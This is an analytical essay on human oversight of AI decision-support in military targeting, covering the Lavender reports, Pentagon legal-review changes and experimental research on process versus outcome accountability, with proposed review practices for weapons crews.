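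Software may also be taking over part of the legal judgement. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to evaluate whether attacking a target would be legal. A lawyer who saw that evaluation first could be anchored by it, much as a supervisor might be by someone else's call that a target is hostile. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) that such systems can inform a decision about whether a target is lawful, but says they must not replace human judgement.

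Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that legal scholars have paid much less attention to decision-support software than to autonomous weapons. They challenge the idea that it simply aids humans. One reason to agree with them is that the software can determine which targets reach the lawyer and what the lawyer learns about them. A human still makes the decision, but relies on a file that the software has largely put together.

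Faster software could also give lawyers more time. If it gathered in a minute what used to take an analyst three hours, staff could use the time saved to look for signs of civilians. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces do better, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Whether it does will depend on how commanders divide that time between checking targets and attacking more of them. The first day in Iran suggests that they chose to attack more.

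### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that listed suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. One officer said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. Checking the target's sex would miss most of those errors, because any man listed by mistake would pass.

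The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A later article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by the Jewish lawyers' association IJL, gives a fuller defence. It says that Israeli procedures confine AI to gathering intelligence in the early stages, and that other people then corroborate the result and legal advisers verify the factual claims and the lawfulness of the attack.

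If lawyers did that in practice, they would be the kind of audience most likely to make intelligence officers careful. But the article describes what the procedures require, so it cannot disprove the officers' account of cursory reviews. That account comes from six anonymous officers, too few to show how common the 20-second review was, and it doesn't establish what lawyers did with the targets afterwards. Records of how long each reviewer had a file open would help settle the matter, if the military keeps them and ever releases them.

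Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. By the same reasoning, an officer whose superiors allow only 20 seconds to decide may not have committed prematurely. But the people on the list, unlike incoming missiles, did not usually force a decision within seconds, so in most cases the shortage of time would have come from the pace the superiors chose. Holding those superiors accountable might then do more than holding the officer accountable, which would do little.

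### Roadblocks or safeguards

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, thinks lawyers and strict rules make soldiers hesitate. In *The War on Warriors* (2024), he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq telling his platoon that they could not shoot someone carrying a rocket-propelled grenade until the man prepared to fire it. Hegseth told his men to ignore the advice. In February 2025, he removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. That September, he told senior officers he was ending "overbearing rules of engagement".

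If the lawyer said what Hegseth remembers, a soldier who obeyed could have died waiting. According to a 2001 New Yorker article by Seymour Hersh, General Tommy Franks cited his lawyer's objections when he refused to let a drone fire at the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the war in Afghanistan. But these stories do not show how often legal advice keeps forces from firing when they should, or how many mistaken attacks it prevents. The police officers who said their colleagues had become reluctant to use force offer some support for Hegseth's view, although they were describing public scrutiny and not legal advice.

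The department has also changed who is available to give advice:

- Civilian-harm staff. By the end of 2024, the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for the programme that the Trump administration later dismantled, according to an article in Just Security, and many worked within planning and targeting.
- Military lawyers. The administration has moved dozens of them to temporary jobs as immigration judges and special attorneys. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, reports that Republicans removed a proposed limit on these transfers from a defence bill.
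- The legal system as a whole. In November 2026, an official discussed a forthcoming review of it, according to Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), an automated analysis of the department's article.

Transferring military lawyers to civilian roles would leave less time for legal review of each target only if those lawyers had been advising on strikes, and many military lawyers work on criminal cases or contracts. Novelly (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* that a Senate provision would have Congress's audit office study how the transfers affect readiness and morale.

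The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025, sent to Congress in August 2026, claims "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes this. Even a perfect legal record would not show that review prevents mistakes, because an honest and reasonable misidentification can be lawful.

Critics warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-supported decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They spoke at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing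 was a poor test of the officials' claim that review makes troops hesitate.

The critics' evidence has a similar weakness to Hegseth's. They can point to Minab and the reports about Lavender, where people seem to have checked too little, but these cases don't show how many mistakes a lawyer with more time would have caught. Commanders could find out by comparing similar strikes that received longer and shorter reviews, counting both the wrong identifications lawyers caught and the real targets that escaped. Most records of such strikes are classified.

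Soldiers disagree with one another as well as with activists. DiNapoli (2026), a serving Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* for meaningful human control of military AI. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate judgement over the use of force.

Congress has begun to propose rules for that judgement. Just Security surveyed six Senate bills and found that nearly all require some form of human control but don't specify how much time and information the human needs. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to assess whether the software's output complies with the law. That would give them part of the lawyer's job, which could help when no lawyer is present but would add to the work of people already short of time.

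A House bill would go further on target identification by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not rely on AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A lawyer could then ask what that source was, and a planner could no longer count Maven's repetition of an old record as confirmation. The bill exempts missile defence, where a crew like the Patriot's would still have only its rules and training.

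## Which forms of scrutiny encourage checking without delaying defence?

Armed forces can choose whether reviewers judge how a supervisor reached a decision (process accountability) or only how it turned out (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two by asking people to estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain their method were more accurate than those who expected to be judged on their results.

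The comparison was not entirely fair. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis on accountability, Sluga points out that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates promised a reward to only the five most accurate people in the outcome group. A bold guess gives a better chance of finishing in the top five than a sensible estimate, so the prize may have encouraged gambling. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also dropped comparatively many people from the outcome group, which could have biased the result.

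Process accountability also did better in most later experiments. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list benefits such as closer attention to evidence and less willingness to keep funding a failing project, but they doubt that the findings apply to real organisations. Experimenters usually did not tell the process group which methods the evaluators approved of, so participants had to think broadly to be safe. Organisations tend to publish the approved method, and employees can satisfy a reviewer by following it even when it is poor.

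By the same reasoning, a supervisor whose reviewers ask only "Did you follow the rules?" knows the acceptable answer in advance and can give it without having examined the target carefully. It is harder to prepare an answer to "What did you check, and what would have changed your mind?"

Sluga's own experiments also weaken the case for process accountability. One repeated an earlier study in which process accountability had improved predictions, and the difference was in the same direction but much smaller. In another, where people had to adapt their decisions to feedback, those judged on outcomes were slightly more accurate than those judged on process. Overall, the differences were small and as likely to favour outcome accountability as process accountability.

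### Ten months of forecasts

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, from August 2014 to June 2015. In it, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their probabilities until each question was settled. All had the same 90-minute training in habits such as looking up how often similar events had happened before.

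Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. The process group received monthly scores based equally on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. The outcome group received accuracy scores, and the hybrid group received both.

The accuracy measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75 per cent chance of happening, and so a 25 per cent chance of not happening, scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table gives the score for each group's averaged forecast, and how often people changed their own forecast after reading a group member's explanation.

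| Group | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The gap between individual forecasters was smaller. The process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. People who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in every group, so the guidelines were not the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that the process group kept to standard practice while the others experimented. Feedback may also have mattered, because the process group learned how each question turned out but did not see its accuracy scores until the season ended.

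The process group's explanations were more persuasive. Whichever group wrote the explanations, 85 per cent of the changes they prompted were improvements. A military unit might therefore want supervisors to explain their methods so that colleagues can learn from them, but also to check those methods against results in case the enemy changes tactics.

In a separate comparison, forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.282, and forecasters who were not accountable scored 0.411. The second group also had no training or feedback. The lack of training probably made little difference, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap.

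Outcome accountability in the tournament covered every forecast, unlike an inquiry into a disaster. Suppose a supervisor rates each of 100 tracks as 80 per cent likely to be hostile, and 80 of them are. The average Brier score is 0.32. A colleague who claims certainty about all 100 scores 0.40, a worse result, despite doing better on each of the 80 hostile tracks. Over many cases this scoring rewards honest doubt, whereas an inquiry into one bad shot would look only at a track on which both were wrong. Few supervisors see 100 real tracks whose identity is later established, but they could see that many in a simulator.

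### Better memory, slower decisions

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles. It reports that accountability has many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but that these do not always carry over to public administration. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports that the most frequent effect was longer decision time, and that 83 per cent of the research took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used students.

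In that article's experiment, which was inspired by Tetlock's murder case, professional regulators judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Those held accountable took longer, remembered the facts more accurately and did not give excess weight to the latest evidence. Accountability therefore appears to improve memory and reduce the effect of evidence order among professionals too.

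Greater accuracy is a less dependable benefit, as Sluga's results show. The review's counts don't measure how large any benefit is. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) explain in its supplement that if two experiments find an effect and a third does not, the effect scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67, whether it was small or large in the two that found it.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Mellers argue that accountability improves analysts' ability only if it changes what information they use or how they use it. Otherwise it trades one kind of error for another. They warn that process rules can become rituals for deflecting criticism, and that people judged on their results can inflate their scores by adding easy predictions or calling errors "almost right". They recommend testing mixtures of process and outcome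 accountability in practice, because theory cannot identify the best one.

If accountability usually slows decisions, the harm from the delay depends on how much time the crew can spare. Suppose an incoming missile will arrive in 60 seconds, the defending missile needs 20 seconds to reach it, and launching takes 5. The crew can keep checking for 35 seconds and still intercept it, though firing sooner would leave time for a second attempt if the first missed. Reviewers who knew that deadline could ask whether the crew had used the time well, instead of praising either speed or patience. If the weapon fires unless somebody stops it, the crew has to finish checking before it launches.

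### Judging before the machine does

A supervisor who has already seen the word "hostile" cannot give an independent second opinion. The console could instead show the track's height, speed and radio replies, let the supervisor enter a judgement, and only then reveal the machine's classification. Any disagreement between the two would be a reason to look again.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested AI support for everyday decisions about food. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer, than when it only explained the suggestion. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so supervisors might resist having to think first even if it worked.

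All of the West Point cadets also answered first, so that experiment cannot show whether the order helped. They took seven or ten seconds to give a first answer, which suggests how long this step might take when the evidence is a single clear picture.

Entering a judgement also means taking a position, and accountable people tend to defend their positions. A supervisor who enters "hostile" might therefore resist a machine's classification of the track as civilian. Reviewers could reduce this risk by judging only the final decision and treating a change of mind as normal.

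The practice becomes a formality if supervisors enter "unsure" for every track, or if someone has already read out the machine's call over the radio. It may also be impossible in a crowded sky, where supervisors often look at a track only because the machine has flagged it.

### Reasons for yes as well as no

Requiring a reason for either answer means that confirming is no longer the easier option, but it does not necessarily make people more accurate. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) had 144 people learn to estimate how toxic various bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 training judgements, chosen at random, well enough for somebody else to reproduce them. This group was no more accurate than the others and did not use different strategies.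 A second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule for toxicity, gave the same result.

However, people were less confident about the judgements they had just explained. Such doubt might be useful before a shot, because it is a reason to check again, but these participants had already answered.

Typing a reason might take half a minute, and saying one aloud perhaps five seconds. Automatically recording the crew's voices, the data on each screen and when people opened it takes none of their time.

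A log can record that someone opened a window, but not whether they read it. If reviewers counted windows, supervisors would have an incentive to open more of them, and could fill every box for reasons with stock phrases such as "matches threat profile". A better rule would require each reason to name an observation that could have come out differently, such as "descending on three successive readings". Aboard the Vincennes, such a rule might have led someone to go back and check the recorded altitudes.

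### Somebody to argue that it is harmless

People who have decided that someone is hostile may find it hard to think of innocent explanations, so a commander could give that task to another person. Under a related rule in place since 2007, analysts at American intelligence agencies should consider alternative explanations where appropriate.

An assigned critic is easy to ignore. In experiments published by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, a devil's advocate prompted less original thinking than a person who really disagreed, and could lead people to think of more reasons for their existing view. People do not always consider real doubts either, as happened with the warning aboard the Vincennes about a commercial aircraft.

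The critic would probably be more useful if given a screen and a task than if asked to argue. The critic would name the most likely innocent explanation and the quickest check that would distinguish it from an attack, then make that check. This might take thirty seconds if another unit answers promptly. In Kabul, a separate analyst would have had time to look into each of the car's stops.

Crews soon stop listening to a critic who objects to every target in the same words. Some crews also need to hear the case that a target is hostile. The Stark's crew already assumed that the approaching jet was harmless, so a critic who only ever argued that targets were harmless would have made matters worse. It would be safer for the critic to argue against whatever the crew currently believes.

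### Reviewing the decisions that went well

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can reveal skipped checks that did no harm, whereas investigating only disasters reveals none until somebody has died. Suppose a supervisor handles 200 hostile calls and skips the check on 40 of them. If reviewers pick ten calls at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped check.

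Random review takes no time during an engagement and gives supervisors regular feedback. Tetlock and Mellers report that even one round of feedback can substantially improve how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The reviews should include rejected calls, because investigators who looked only at mistaken attacks would find no fault with a supervisor who rejected every call.

Morris and Moore (2000) studied pilots' accounts of their own near accidents and found that pilots who answered to an organisation were less likely to consider what they themselves could have done better. If weapons crews react the same way, reviewers will learn more from near misses when they keep the reviews separate from discipline. Waring's finding that officers do better when they expect fair treatment also suggests this.

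The reviews could become a formality if colleagues approve one another's decisions, or if units choose which cases to submit. Reviewers also need to know what the target really was, and although they can identify an aircraft that lands, they may never be able to identify a burnt-out lorry.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Random review suits decisions of any length because it happens afterwards. The table shows how the other practices could fit the time available, as inferred from how long each step would take.

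| Practice | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | In training only | One quick entry | A written assessment |
| A reason either way | Automatic recording only | One spoken sentence | A written reason that cites evidence |
| Someone to argue the other side | A question rehearsed in training | One critic and one check | A separate analyst with access to the sources |

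A crew with only seconds to decide has to rely on its training, so expecting more questions afterwards is unlikely to improve the decision unless it has already changed what the crew practised. Drills can make one fast check automatic, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. They need to include friendly aircraft that look hostile, because a crew that meets only real attackers in training learns that checking wastes time.

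Commanders can also decide in advance what evidence is enough to justify firing, when a weapon may fire automatically and which routes friendly aircraft will use. They have days or months to make these decisions, which leaves time for the slower forms of scrutiny. A critic can challenge a draft rule, and those drafting it can record how many friendly aircraft they expect to be hit under it. Somebody must then check the rule against results, because a crew that correctly follows an outdated rule can still fire on the wrong aircraft.
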